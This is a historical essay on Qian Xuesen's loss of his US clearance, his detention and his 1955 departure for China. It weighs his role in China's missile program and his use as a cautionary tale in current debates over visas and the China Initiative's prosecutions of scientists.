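# Qian Xuesen's 1955 expulsion as a warning about driving away Chinese AI researchers

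## How Qian lost his clearance and left the United States

Qian Xuesen (1911–2009) was a Chinese rocket scientist who made his name at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). In 1950 he lost his security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information, and in 1955 he sailed for China, where he headed the missile program. American records of his time call him Tsien Hsue-shen. Writers on science policy now cite his case as a warning. In *Tensions of the Endless Frontier*, written on a 2023–24 Wilson Center fellowship, the historian Shellen Wu uses it to argue that punishing individual scientists can have "unforeseen and lasting repercussions", with today's contest with China over artificial intelligence talent in mind. A more heated essay, *America's Greatest Strategic Blunder*, traces the Chinese-made jets and missiles that Pakistan used against India in May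 2025 back to the day he lost his clearance. *The American Promise*, a Macmillan history textbook for American students, makes the same point, saying that the anti-communist scare of those years "delivered a brilliant scientist to the nation's enemy." The common claim, which is partly right, is that the United States acted on a groundless suspicion and threw out a man who wanted to stay.

### An American career

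Qian earned an engineering degree in Shanghai in 1934 and went to the United States the next year on a Boxer Indemnity scholarship, which the US government funded with reparations it had forced China to pay after the uprising of 1900. He began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where, according to Wu, he struggled with the long hours of wind-tunnel testing. In 1936 he moved to Caltech to work under Theodore von Kármán, a Hungarian-born aerodynamicist. In a memoir chapter titled *Dr. Tsien of Red China*, von Kármán wrote that Qian at thirty-six was "an undisputed genius".

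At Caltech, Qian joined a small group of young men, centered on the student Frank Malina, who built rockets as a hobby. Their work was so dangerous that the campus called them the Suicide Squad. In 1943 Qian and two others from the group drafted the first document to use the name Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). JPL became the Army's rocket center in Pasadena and later a NASA laboratory. In 1945 the Army gave Qian the temporary rank of colonel and sent him to Germany with a team of scientists, where he was one of the first people to question Wernher von Braun, who had led the design of the V-2 missile. After working as a professor at MIT, he returned to Caltech in 1949 to hold a chair in jet propulsion and direct a new research center. He had been a permanent resident since 1947. By most accounts he applied for citizenship in 1949, though his wife later said that he never had.

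### Clearance, baggage and arrest

On June 6, 1950, the Army withdrew Qian's clearance, and FBI agents questioned him about friends he had made in the late 1930s. The FBI investigated Qian, but the military had issued his clearance, so the many retellings that have the FBI revoking it are mistaken.

Iris Chang's biography, *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995), gives the fullest account of what set this off. The space historian Dwayne Day, in *A dragon in winter* (2008), summarizes it as a misunderstanding that got out of hand. Qian had asked to travel to China to see his elderly parents, as he had done in 1947 with official approval. The request made one official uneasy, and while the government was considering it, the FBI found a list of people at a social gathering that it took for a meeting of "Professional Unit 122", a Communist Party cell in Pasadena. Army intelligence had heard the same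 allegation by the early 1940s, but the Army had kept Qian on secret work. But by 1950 the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, the Communists had won China's civil war, and Britain had exposed Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, as a Soviet spy.

Von Kármán instead said that the FBI turned on Qian because he refused to testify against Sidney Weinbaum, the chemist who had organized the Pasadena gatherings. But Weinbaum's perjury trial did not open until August 30. Unless agents had pressed Qian much earlier, his refusal cannot explain what the Army did in June, though it may have made things worse.

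Two weeks after losing his clearance, Qian announced that he would resign and leave for China. In August he went to see Dan Kimball, the under secretary of the Navy, whom he knew personally, and wept as he described the FBI's visits. Kimball sent him to a lawyer and urged him to stay. Meanwhile the packing company that was shipping his library told US Customs that some of the papers bore the words "Secret" and "Confidential", and officials raided the warehouse. The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), the agency that then handled deportations, forbade him to leave on August 23 and arrested him two weeks later. It held him at Terminal Island, a federal prison near the port of Los Angeles, until someone posted $15,000 bail on September 23.

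The examiners found nothing classified in Qian's papers. Much of the material was his own work, and the rest included lecture notes, press clippings and logarithm tables that Qian suggested someone had mistaken for codes. The government never charged him with espionage, though accounts often say that it charged him and then cleared him. Without a charge, there was nothing for a court to dismiss, and the suspicion lingered. As late as August 1955, an American ambassador told his Chinese counterpart that whether Qian had tried to take secrets with him was a "question of fact".

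### Ordered out and forbidden to leave

Qian faced a deportation case, a civil matter that immigration officers decide without a jury. The INS held its hearing in Los Angeles on November 15, 1950. According to Wu, the hearing produced no conclusive evidence of ties to the Communist Party. Qian conceded that he might have attended social gatherings in the late 1930s that might have been Communist meetings. On April 26, 1951, the INS ruled that he had been a party member, which was enough to make a foreigner deportable. It then confined him to Los Angeles County.

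The government had ordered Qian out but would not let him leave, a contradiction the *New York Times* reported in March 1953, citing the district immigration chief. Wu attributes it to the FBI trying to keep his knowledge in the country while the INS tried to get rid of an alleged Communist. But detaining Chinese scientists was also a more deliberate policy than this explanation suggests. Everett Drumright, a State Department official, described its history in a May 1954 memorandum, *Certain Mainland Chinese Prevented from Departing From the United States*. From late 1950 the Justice Department, which oversaw both the FBI and the INS, had stopped technically trained Chinese from going home, at first as a temporary measure. In April 1952 a committee of several departments recommended that a Defense Department board identify those whose training made their departure dangerous. About 120 people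 were still under such orders when Drumright wrote. Qian's case was odd because he was also under a deportation order.

For nearly five years after that, Qian taught at Caltech under surveillance, without access to secret work, and could not travel to most scientific conferences. Writers usually call this "house arrest", though he was not confined to his house. Wu says it lasted two years, while most others say five. According to Day, officials reasoned that after five years Qian would no longer know any valuable secrets. Day objects that Qian himself mattered far more than what he knew in 1950.

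Qian's work in those years supports the objection. In 1952 he and two co-authors published a paper on the automatic navigation of a long-range rocket. In 1954 he published *Engineering Cybernetics*, a book on servomechanisms, which are devices that measure and correct their own error, as an autopilot does. Its eighteen chapters ran from systems with many interacting variables to John von Neumann's ideas on getting reliable results from unreliable parts, and it became a founding text on automation in several languages. None of this work was secret. The classified designs of 1950 became outdated during the waiting period, as its planners wanted, but the wait did not stop him from working on the guidance and control problems that any missile program has to solve.

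### Was he traded for captured airmen?

The diplomatic record of 1954 and 1955 supports a looser connection between Qian's release and that of American fliers than the swap described in a popular version of the story. *Qian Xuesen*, on the site Historical Record of Chinese Americans, for instance, describes him as leaving "in exchange for the repatriation of American pilots".

Washington and Beijing had no formal relations, and each was holding people the other wanted. Yafeng Xia (2021), in *Negotiating the Return of Civilians*, puts the numbers at about 40 Americans in Chinese prisons and roughly 175 Chinese scientists and students whom the United States had stopped from leaving. American officials considered a trade. In May 1954 the attorney general would not review the Chinese cases unless the State Department promised to release people only in direct exchange for Americans. Drumright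 called that "dubious morally and legally", but his boss, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, wanted the British diplomat acting as go-between to make "as much of a bargaining point as possible" out of letting the Chinese go. But in April 1955 the Chinese Foreign Ministry (1955) instructed an envoy to avoid a tit-for-tat exchange.

The State Department told its delegation in Geneva that, by June 1954, an informal Defense Department review had found only one person who could not be permitted to leave: Qian, Caltech's "guided missiles expert". His name was first on a list of five that the delegation had just cabled home, which suggests that the Chinese were already asking about him. The same telegram included the surprising statement that "he no longer wishes to leave." The government lifted the other restraining orders over the following months. Herbert Hoover Jr. later informed the American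 negotiator, in *Telegram 678 to Geneva*, that by late March 1955 only Qian's was left.

On June 15, 1955, Qian wrote to Chen Shutong, a senior member of China's legislature, asking for help to get home. On July 31 China freed eleven American airmen whom it had convicted of crimes, and the next day ambassadors from the two countries opened talks in Geneva. Neither the reason Beijing gave for the release nor its internal one involved Qian. Beijing told the United Nations secretary-general, Dag Hammarskjöld, that it had freed the airmen for the sake of its friendship with him, according to a note to one of Ambassador Johnson's telegrams from Geneva. Xia shows that, internally, the Foreign Ministry wanted to take away an American pretext and open the way to talks between foreign ministers.

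*Telegram From Ambassador U. Alexis Johnson to the Department of State* records that on August 2 Johnson, the American ambassador, assured his counterpart Wang Bingnan "formally and categorically" that no Chinese student was being held back, and that the United States was not restraining any Chinese civilian who wanted to go. This was untrue in Qian's case, because the INS did not revoke the order until August 3. The Chinese side evidently had not heard about the revocation. On August 7 the Chinese Foreign Ministry scolded Wang for letting the American claim pass when he could have produced Qian's letter to counter it. Wang raised the case on August 8, and Johnson replied, according to his *Telegram 354 from Geneva*, that "if he wants to go he can."

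The airmen were free before the talks began, and Qian's order had been lifted before Wang mentioned him. This leaves little room for a bargain struck at Geneva over Qian, but the two releases could still be connected. The INS acted three days after the airmen walked out. An American ambassador was already on record saying that nobody was under restraint, and clearing Qian's case, the last awkward one, made that true. Wu also cites a memorandum in which Dulles proposed to President Eisenhower that the United States exchange the remaining Chinese students for American prisoners. "Trade" fairly describes the policy toward the whole group, and the timing suggests one for Qian too, but no telegram in this exchange describes his release as given in return for anything. Beijing used his letter tactically, to help show why Chinese citizens in the United States needed a protector. It wanted India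 to act for them, a step it thought would amount to American recognition.

### "Deported"

Qian sailed from Los Angeles on September 17, 1955, on the liner *President Cleveland*. Two other scientists whom the government had once kept from leaving had booked the same ship. Qian had told the INS when he planned to leave, and no officer forced him aboard. Hoover was by then insisting that any departure depended on "volition", the individual's own choice. Qian reached Hong Kong on October 8 and crossed into mainland China the same day.

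Nearly every retelling says that the United States deported Qian, which is legally defensible but misleading about what happened in 1955. Under the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952, a foreigner who leaves while under a deportation order counts as deported, no matter who pays the fare, and the 1951 order against Qian was apparently still in force. But the government's last act was to stop preventing him from leaving. "Expulsion" better describes the five years as a whole, in which officials took away his work, branded him a Communist and told him he could not remain.

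### The case against him

Whether Qian belonged to the Communist Party is a separate question from whether he was a spy, and the evidence on the two has shifted in different directions.

Chang found no evidence of either in his INS file, but she cautioned that she had only part of his FBI file and that Qian had not given her an interview. Most writers accepted her finding for years. Then Fraser MacDonald, a historical geographer, studied FBI files for *Escape from Earth* (2019), a history of the Caltech rocket group, and concluded that Qian had joined the party in 1938, about when Malina did. For people in that circle, membership was in good part a stand against fascism and against racial segregation at home, and MacDonald does not take it as a sign of loyalty to Moscow.

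The documents leave some room for argument about whether Qian had been a Communist Party member. Wu writes that Qian never appeared on a membership roster, while *America's Greatest Strategic Blunder* mentions an FBI claim that he was on a 1938 list under the alias "John Decker". Both could be true if the only entry was under a false name. If MacDonald is right, the INS reached a correct finding in 1951 on thin evidence, and Qian's denials were false. That would weaken the claim that the FBI simply invented his membership. One could still object that the government had trusted Qian through a world war and then wrecked his career over a political attachment from his student days.

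There was no evidence in 1950 that Qian was a spy, and none has emerged since. The most official claim that he was one comes from the Cox Report, which a House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox published in 1999 after allegations that China had acquired American nuclear and rocket secrets. The Cox Report said the charge that Qian spied for China was "presumed to be true", and repeatedly said that he had worked on the Titan, an intercontinental missile. Day found that the Air Force got approval for what became the Titan in April 1955 and awarded the contract that October, a month after Qian had sailed. By then he had been without a clearance for five years. Chang, whose book the committee cited, protested that the committee had misused her research.

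Day at first suspected careless congressional staff and doubted that the Defense Department had told the committee any such thing, but it had. Steven Aftergood (2008), in *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret of Time Travel*, reported that a newly declassified 1998 Defense Intelligence Agency briefing contained the Titan claim. Allen Thomson, a former CIA analyst, told Aftergood that Qian had become "a convenient boogeyman" and that nobody had checked the facts. Such a large error by the government's own intelligence service is a reason to give the committee's presumption no weight as evidence.

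### Pushed out, or wanting to go

Kimball later called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did", adding that "we forced him to go." He knew Qian and had tried to keep him, so he is a well-placed witness, though hardly a neutral one. Official Chinese accounts differ. Wu describes an exhibit in Shanghai that presents Qian's 1955 journey as a "voluntary" return out of love for the homeland.

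Qian's conduct doesn't fully fit either version. In 1947 he was in China, newly married, and chose to return to his American job. In the summer of 1950 he announced that he was leaving for good, yet he seems to have told Kimball that he meant to come back after dealing with family matters. He then dropped the plan and fought the deportation order for about three years. In June 1954 American officials believed he wanted to stay, but a year later he wrote to Beijing asking for help to leave. Either he changed his mind during the long wait, or he had been telling the authorities what it was safe to tell them. He had reason to sound settled while he was under surveillance, and to sound eager to leave when he asked Beijing for help. Von Kármán thought that he left "bitter" over unjust treatment, which would make that treatment the cause of his departure.

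Comparing Qian with other Chinese in the United States slightly favors the view that he was pushed out. The Committee on Educational Interchange Policy, an American body that followed foreign students, counted about 150 Chinese whom the government had held back after 1951. Apparently only 39 of them left once the orders ended, so detention alone was not enough to send most of them home. Qian had lost more than most of them, including access to much of his field and any prospect of citizenship. A closer parallel, from Wu's study, is the physicist Chien-Shiung Wu, who moved in the same small circle of Chinese students in California and whose wedding Qian filmed in 1942. She and her husband also planned to return to China, but they kept putting it off as the civil war went badly for the Nationalists, and her father advised them to stay away. No agency opened a case against them. She stayed in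 the United States and became president of the American Physical Society.

Nobody has satisfactorily explained why, in August 1955, the Defense Department gave up the one man it had refused to release fourteen months earlier. It may have decided that the secrets he knew were out of date, or the White House may have cared more about the Geneva talks than about keeping him. Qian did not help to settle the question. He turned down an invitation to visit the United States because he wanted an apology first, and after he retired in 1991 he refused to speak to Westerners.

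## What Qian did for China's missile program

Because Qian kept silent, the second half of his life is much less well documented than the first. Chang could not get into Chinese archives, and only the last two of her biography's twenty-five chapters cover the years after 1955. The warning depends on those years, because if Qian made little difference to China, driving him out was unjust but not a strategic mistake.

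### Starting a missile industry

Few of Qian's new colleagues knew much about rocket propulsion. According to Perrett's *Qian Xuesen Laid Foundation For Space Rise in China* (2008), Qian's first institute had one telephone, and his own books became a key resource.

Within months Qian was advising the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, who sent him to lecture at military bases around the country. On February 17, 1956, he sent the leadership a proposal for an aviation and missile industry, covering its organization, research, design and production. According to *China's space development history* (Erickson, 2014), Premier Zhou Enlai chaired a meeting on the proposal on March 14, and on May 26 he decided that China would develop missiles without waiting until everything was ready. On October 8, a year to the day after Qian crossed the border, China set up the Fifth Academy, the defense ministry's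 missile research body, with Qian as director.

This sequence supports the strongest claim any of these historians makes for Qian, which is Zuoyue Wang's statement in *Transnational Science during the Cold War* (2010) that China decided to launch a missile program "in large part due to the return of Qian." But the leaders he addressed already had a reason to want missiles. Mao Zedong had approved an atomic bomb program on January 15, 1955, eight months before Qian sailed, and a bomb is of little use without a way to deliver it. Qian probably had more influence on when China chose missiles, and on how far it favored them over aircraft, than on whether it built them. Erickson gives him a critical role in putting missiles ahead of aircraft. That priority made sense because China's H-6 bomber could reach neither Moscow nor Washington.

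Qian later wrote that at the academy "the pressing problem was to teach, not immediately to do independent research." Chang found that Qian often answered engineers' technical questions by telling them to look in a published book, frequently an American one. Much of what he passed on had therefore never been secret, which supports Day's objection to the five-year wait.

Qian also brought management methods to the program. In 1962 he urged it to adopt PERT, a scheduling technique from the US Navy's Polaris missile project that puts every task on a single flow chart. Erickson considers this an advantage that even the Soviet Union lacked. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against the party bureaucracy and intellectuals, disrupted its use from 1966. Above all, Qian had access to China's leaders, and in 1964 he tutored Mao in science. Li Jin, a former subordinate, told Chang that Mao and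 Zhou "listened to him. He got us the funding."

### From a Soviet copy to a satellite

China's first missile, the Dongfeng 1, flew on November 5, 1960. It was a copy of the Soviet R-2, itself a development of the German V-2. Qian did not design it, but he ran the academy that copied it. In 1957 he had gone to Moscow with a secret delegation seeking something better than the first Soviet samples.

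With the Dongfeng 2, Chinese engineers moved from copying to modifying. The first missile failed on March 31, 1962, because its design allowed vibrations that the weak engine structure could not withstand. Qian flew to the test base to direct the investigation. The academy put more effort into overall system design and ground testing, and the missile flew successfully on June 29, 1964. The investigation is the clearest case of Qian taking charge of a technical problem on a particular missile.

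On October 27, 1966, a Dongfeng 2A carried a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometers, over an area where 10,000 people lived, and the warhead exploded above its target. Erickson's account of the test does not mention Qian and concludes that Qian had no decisive role in the nuclear program. Qian's contribution was the organization that had developed the missile.

Qian's role in China's first satellite is better documented and less flattering. Kulacki and Lewis (2009) reconstruct it from Chinese-language histories in *A Place for One's Mat*. In 1958 Qian led the Chinese Academy of Sciences group that was planning a satellite. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous drive for rapid industrialization, was under way that June when Qian spoke first at a planning meeting and set what they call an "overly enthusiastic tone". The academy's leaders soon promised a satellite by October 1959, which its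 scientists knew was impossible.

Zhao Jiuzhang, a German-trained meteorologist, revived the idea of a satellite after watching a Dongfeng 2 test in 1964, and took it to Zhou. Qian made a parallel proposal to the defense science committee, which controlled the missiles needed to launch one. Zhao then lost his posts in the Cultural Revolution, and in October 1968 he killed himself. Qian, by then the head of a new space technology academy, gave Zhao's job to Sun Jiadong, a Moscow-trained engineer from the Fifth Academy. He also backed Sun's plan to strip the satellite down until it could do little more than broadcast the opening of "The East Is Red". Scientists who had worked on the original design strongly objected. The satellite was launched on April 24, 1970, making China the fifth country to launch one, but it was a poor foundation for space science.

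### Soviet rockets and other returnees

Qian was one of several advantages China's program had. In September 1956 the Soviet Union agreed to send two R-1 missiles and five professors, and to take fifty Chinese students. The R-1s were replicas of the V-2. A broader agreement followed in October 1957, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted Mao's support in the Communist world. (Erickson dates the agreement to 1956, but Kulacki and Lewis's date fits the order of events better.) Moscow then delivered eleven R-2s and about a hundred experts. Relations were already worsening, and the last Soviet advisers left by August 24, 1960. Seventeen days later the Chinese launched a Soviet-made R-2 with Chinese-made propellant.

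Two Chinese projects that had no Soviet help suggest how much that help mattered. Wang Xiji, an engineer trained at Virginia Tech, began building research rockets in Shanghai in 1958 without foreign instructors or equipment. His first design never left the test stand. A smaller one climbed eight kilometers in February 1960. Two young women had made engine parts for it by hand, and the crew loaded its fuel with a bicycle pump. Wang also had far less money than the Fifth Academy, so Soviet help cannot explain the whole gap in results.

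The other project was in Qian's own field, solid-fuel missiles. In California he had directed research for the Private A, which Perrett describes as the first American solid-fuel missile to perform successfully. China had no Soviet solid-fuel missile to copy, so its engineers searched foreign publications for hints about propellants. They started in the late 1950s, but by Erickson's account the resulting submarine missile did not have a successful test launch until 1988. The Cultural Revolution caused much of the delay, and Qian's expertise clearly could not make up for the lack of a working example and a stable workplace.

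Many other scientists had come home. About 5,000 Chinese students and scholars were in the United States in 1949, and Zuoyue Wang estimates that hundreds went back between late that year and autumn 1951. At first the State Department encouraged them, hoping they would spread American influence. By 1956, 129 returnees from the United States had joined the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where they held a quarter of the posts at associate research fellow level. Erickson counts about a hundred Western-trained returnees in the founding generation of the space industry. One of the best known, Ren Xinmin, had a doctorate from the University of Michigan, went home in 1949 and later became chief designer of China's first communications satellite. Nine of the 23 scientists whom the Chinese government honored in 1999 for the bomb, missile and satellite programs had returned between 1949 and 1957.

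The state also gave the missile program priority for people and money. In May 1956 officials from 33 agencies agreed to give up thirty top specialists and more than a hundred graduates for the new program. By 1961 fourteen missile factories employed over 15,000 people. During the famine that followed the Great Leap, the military gave the academy's scientists and engineers special food rations. In the Cultural Revolution, Zhou put Qian and other leading scientists under state protection, while the aircraft industry had no such protection and suffered badly.

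Qian had argued for that priority, so it is partly his achievement. But China's first astronaut program shows how little he could do without the leaders' backing. After the 1970 satellite launch, he spoke in favor of putting a Chinese astronaut into orbit, and Mao approved a plan to do so by 1973. Mao disbanded the astronaut corps the year after he approved the plan, following his defense minister's death in an alleged coup attempt, and the project continued without funds. In letters in 1977 and 1978, Qian pressed for a crash program to put someone in space by 1985. Deng Xiaoping, Mao's eventual successor, canceled the project in August 1978.

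### The "father of Chinese spaceflight"

Chang writes that Qian "initiated and oversaw" programs for some of China's earliest missiles, its first satellite and the Silkworm anti-ship missile. Kulacki and Lewis counter that he "was not the principal designer of any of China's rockets or satellites". They describe him as above all a cheerleader, and they treat the idea that China might have had no missiles without him as an American myth that owes more to arguments about McCarthyism than to Chinese history. When the *New York Times* obituary said Qian had "single-handedly" led China's space and missile efforts, Lewis (2009) replied in *Qian Xuesen (1911-2009)*, "No, he didn't. Not single-handedly, at least."

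The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because someone can start and oversee a program without designing its rockets, and both accounts describe Qian as the link between the engineers and the leadership. Kulacki and Lewis also have less evidence about the missiles than about the satellite, where they are convincing because they can follow the decisions almost week by week. Their case studies cover two satellites and the astronaut program, and they leave Soviet aid and the military space programs to a fuller history.

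Two later studies look at how Qian became so famous. Between 1991 and 2001 the state gave him a series of honors, officially for his work on defense and space. In *The Making of an Intellectual Hero*, Ning Wang (2011) argues that the real reasons were his political loyalty and the party's need for a model intellectual after it crushed the 1989 Tiananmen protests, since many scientists had sympathized with the protesters. *The Celebrification of Qian Xuesen* (Geppert, 2025) finds that Chinese press reports on the 1964 missile test and the 1970 satellite did not mention him. A Chinese newspaper called him "father of Chinese missiles" in 1983, borrowing the phrase from an American news agency, and the first Chinese book to call him father of the space program came out in 1995. Hua Di, a former colleague who left China after 1989, told Chang that the country needed a symbol and that nobody else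 had as high a reputation. Qian himself called the title "unscientific" because missiles and satellites were the work of millions of people.

These studies are a good reason to distrust the title, but they do not show that Qian's contribution was small. Newspapers had obvious reasons not to name the people behind a weapons program in 1964. Tiananmen cannot account for all of the publicity either, since the *People's Daily* ran 88 articles mentioning him in 1988, the year before. Some familiar praise still needs careful handling. Zhou is supposed to have said of the Geneva negotiations with the Americans, in the late 1950s, that winning back Qian "alone made the talks worthwhile", but Erickson takes the remark from an official history published in 1992, when the state was building Qian up. The posts Qian received in 1956 are better evidence of what the leaders thought of him at the time.

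### China without Qian

In the late 1950s, Soviet specialists were helping China copy anti-ship missiles and several other kinds. But the warning, in its strongest form, implies that China would have had no missiles without Qian. A review of Chang's book in the Los Angeles Times' *NONFICTION* column (1996) came close to that claim, saying that the Silkworm "might not exist" had the United States not deported Qian.

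The atomic bomb is a better test of how much China needed Qian, because he had no decisive role in building it. Chinese scientists lost Soviet help in 1959 and exploded a bomb in October 1964, less than four months after the first successful Dongfeng 2 flight. Their leaders included Western-trained scientists such as Deng Jiaxian, who earned a doctorate at Purdue in 1950 and returned to China the same year. Evidently, China could complete a very difficult weapons project on a similar schedule without Qian, as long as it had other people with advanced training.

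China got a great deal out of just under four years of Soviet missile aid because the Fifth Academy was there almost from the start to absorb it. If the decision of May 1956 had come two years later, Chinese engineers would have had about half as long to learn from Soviet experts. This timing weakens the argument that Qian changed very little because the Soviet Union supplied the first designs, other returnees could improve on them, and Mao wanted a way to deliver his bomb. Those returnees could design rockets, but none arrived with Qian's combination of experience in a major missile program, an international reputation and influence with the premier.

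The evidence therefore suggests that China would have built missiles without Qian, but some years later. None of these historians estimates how many. A few years seems more likely than a decade, because by 1964 China would have had a bomb and no good way to deliver it, and the leadership would have devoted heavy resources to developing one.

### What the United States lost

Losing Qian hurt the United States less than it helped China, which had almost nobody like him. Most of the American loss came in 1950, when the Army shut him out of secret work, not in 1955. In 1949 he had described a winged rocket that Perrett says helped inspire Dyna-Soar, an Air Force spaceplane project of the late 1950s. With a clearance he might have worked on it. But the United States had many other rocket engineers, and its missile programs went ahead without him. It also kept most of the Chinese students who had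 been there in 1949, including the physicists Chen Ning Yang and Tsung Dao Lee, who won the Nobel Prize in 1957.

For a long time, the missiles Qian helped China build threatened the Soviet Union more than the United States. After the two countries fell out, Moscow became a primary target, and China stationed missiles in its west to bring the city within range. Perrett concludes that Qian's work probably served American interests in those years. But the Dongfeng 4, which China deployed in 1980, could hit the American island of Guam as well as Moscow. China first deployed a missile that could reach the continental United States, the Dongfeng 5, in August 1981, almost twenty-six years after Qian sailed from Los Angeles, and it had only two of them in silos.

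## Prosecutions, visa limits and the scientists who leave

Writers who cite Qian today are mostly warning that a government can lose scientists without deporting them. An indictment can close a laboratory long before trial, and a visa refusal can end a scientist's American career without any finding against them. Other scientists may leave or stop applying for grants because they fear being next, which critics call a chilling effect.

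### Qian as an argument against new rules

In 2018 the US government shortened visas for Chinese graduate students in some high-tech fields from up to five years to one. Jenne, in *It's Not Rocket Science, Except When it is*, warned that singling out one community could "backfire" and gave Qian as the example. Godkin (2020), in *Lingering Specters*, retold Qian's story in response to a plan to put fixed end dates on student visas.

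Just Security's *Anti-Asian Prejudice Undermines U.S. National Security* (2022) blames Qian's expulsion on racial prejudice and says that the government "continues to repeat the same mistakes it made in the 1950s". The record supports a narrower claim, because officials also prosecuted Sidney Weinbaum, who was not Chinese. Qian's nationality probably mattered less in the first accusations than in the later orders not to leave the country. As evidence about the present, the article cites a 2021 survey in which 51 percent of scientists of Chinese descent feared government surveillance, compared with 12 percent of other scientists. These figures do not show how many people left.

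The best-known use of the story is an essay by Kathleen Kingsbury, opinion editor of the *New York Times*, published on May 30, 2025, two days after the State Department said it would revoke Chinese students' visas. Kingsbury writes that expelling Qian "gave China the one resource it lacked to challenge American dominance in Asia", namely scientific prowess, in a passage reprinted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2025). This credits Qian alone for work that many people did. She also repeats the error that prosecutors cleared Qian of espionage charges.

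Both articles have good grounds for saying that the United States treated Qian badly and that China gained from it. But they assume that current policies drive out people who would otherwise have stayed, and that those people matter to China as Qian did. Kingsbury's comparison is weak on the second point, because Qian was a 43-year-old professor running a research center when he sailed, and the visa announcement was about students.

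### The China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. The Department of Justice (2021) justified the focus on China by saying that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60 percent of trade secret cases had some link to China. These percentages cover only cases that prosecutors chose to bring, so they are an imperfect guide to how much theft occurred and who was responsible.

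One of the program's ten goals was to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in universities and laboratories whom China might recruit to transfer technology. This goal led prosecutors to campuses, where espionage is hard to prove because most of the work is meant for publication, but omissions on grant forms are much easier to find. Prosecutors therefore charged several professors with fraud or false statements for not disclosing Chinese posts and funding, without alleging that they had stolen anything.

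Counts of the cases differ, partly because the department's public list gave only examples. In *DOJ Emboldens China by Ending Initiative*, Michael Ellis (2022), a lawyer at the conservative Heritage Foundation, counts 16 prosecutions for economic espionage or trade secret theft, 12 matters involving fraud on universities or grant agencies, and several cases against unregistered Chinese agents. By his count, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) go too far in *Caught in the Crossfire* when they say the program "mostly targeted" academic scientists, although the academic cases did the most to frighten universities.

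Critics usually cite the outcomes. Just Security reports that 88 percent of defendants were of Chinese heritage and that only 25 percent were convicted, figures that match a database *MIT Technology Review* published in December 2021. The conviction rate is low partly because it counts everyone charged, including many people in China whom American courts could not reach, such as the four Chinese soldiers indicted for hacking the credit bureau Equifax. The academic cases are a better test of the charges, because most of those defendants were in the United States and could contest them.

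### Gang Chen and Anming Hu

Gang Chen came from China in 1989, became an American citizen in 2000 and later headed MIT's mechanical engineering department. Agents arrested him on January 14, 2021. According to the Department of Justice's *MIT Professor Indicted on Charges Relating to Grant Fraud*, he had received about $29 million in foreign funding since 2013, including $19 million from a university in Shenzhen. The department also alleged that he had belonged to at least two Chinese talent programs, which recruit researchers working abroad, and had advised the Chinese government as an "overseas expert". The indictment charged him with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement on a tax return.

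The fraud charge rested on Chen's 2017 application for an Energy Department grant, which left out his Chinese posts. Such an omission is criminal only if it is material, meaning it could have affected the agency's decision. A year after the arrest, according to Fox Business' *US dismisses criminal charges against MIT professor accused of hiding China ties*, an Energy Department official told prosecutors that the agency did not think Chen had been required to disclose the posts. The government dropped every charge on January 20, 2022. In the Department of Justice's *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins*, the chief federal prosecutor in Massachusetts cited new information about materiality and said her office could "no longer meet our burden of proof at trial."

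By then Chen's laboratory had closed and his research group dispersed. Chen said in a statement released by his lawyers, Nixon Peabody (2022), that the program "continues to bring unwarranted fear to the academic community", but he stayed at MIT.

Prosecutors had already lost the case of Anming Hu, a nanotechnologist at the University of Tennessee whom they accused of hiding work for a Beijing university from NASA. The FBI admitted at the trial that it had watched him for two years after he refused to spy for the United States, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. The jury could not agree. The judge then acquitted Hu because the evidence that he had meant to defraud NASA was unconvincing (Thomas, 2021). Part of the judge's reasoning, quoted by the local television station WBIR, was that a man trying to hide his Chinese ties would be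 unlikely to highlight a Chinese collaborator in paperwork meant for NASA. The university had cut ties with Hu soon after he was charged. The department's list of cases, updated two months after the acquittal, does not list him under 2020 or 2021.

Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative on February 23, 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the cases, but that grouping them under China's name had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard when prosecuting people with ties to China. He also said the grant prosecutions risked creating a chilling atmosphere for science. His division would supervise such cases and look for evidence of intent and materiality, and scientists who corrected their past omissions would be less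 likely to face charges.

### The case for prosecuting

Some of the thefts were real and serious. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal fan blade technology from General Electric's aviation division. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, describes several employees who stole for Chinese partners. Xiaorong You, an engineer at Coca-Cola, had access to other companies' formulas for coating food packaging, which had cost about $120 million to develop. She photographed her computer screen to get around the security system and planned to compete with the formulas' owners through a new company in China. Yu Long, who worked for an aerospace research center, tried to fly to China with documents on the engines of the F-22 and F-35 fighters.

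These convictions are a good reason to prosecute thieves, but they do less to justify a program named after one country. Agents arrested Long in 2014, four years before the China Initiative began, and Olsen promised to keep bringing such cases after it ended.

Ellis also answers the charge of racial profiling. He argues that China's intelligence services and talent programs seek out people of Chinese descent, so an honest investigation will turn up more of them, just as investigations of the Irish Republican Army probably involved more Irish Americans. This plausibly explains who comes under suspicion, but not why weak cases went to court. Ellis attributes those cases to the fact that prosecutors often cannot use their best evidence because it is classified. Outsiders cannot check this, and it does not fit Chen's case, which collapsed over what the Energy Department had required him to disclose.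 Ellis also concedes that before January 2021 nobody required agencies to record much of the information needed for these prosecutions. This helps his critics more than it helps him, because it means scientists faced prison over disclosures that the government did not consistently track.

The most famous conviction was that of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry. In December 2021 a jury found that he had lied about his ties to Wuhan University of Technology, which had paid him $50,000 a month. In 2025 he took a post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen, which suggests that even a justified prosecution can lead a scientist to move to China.

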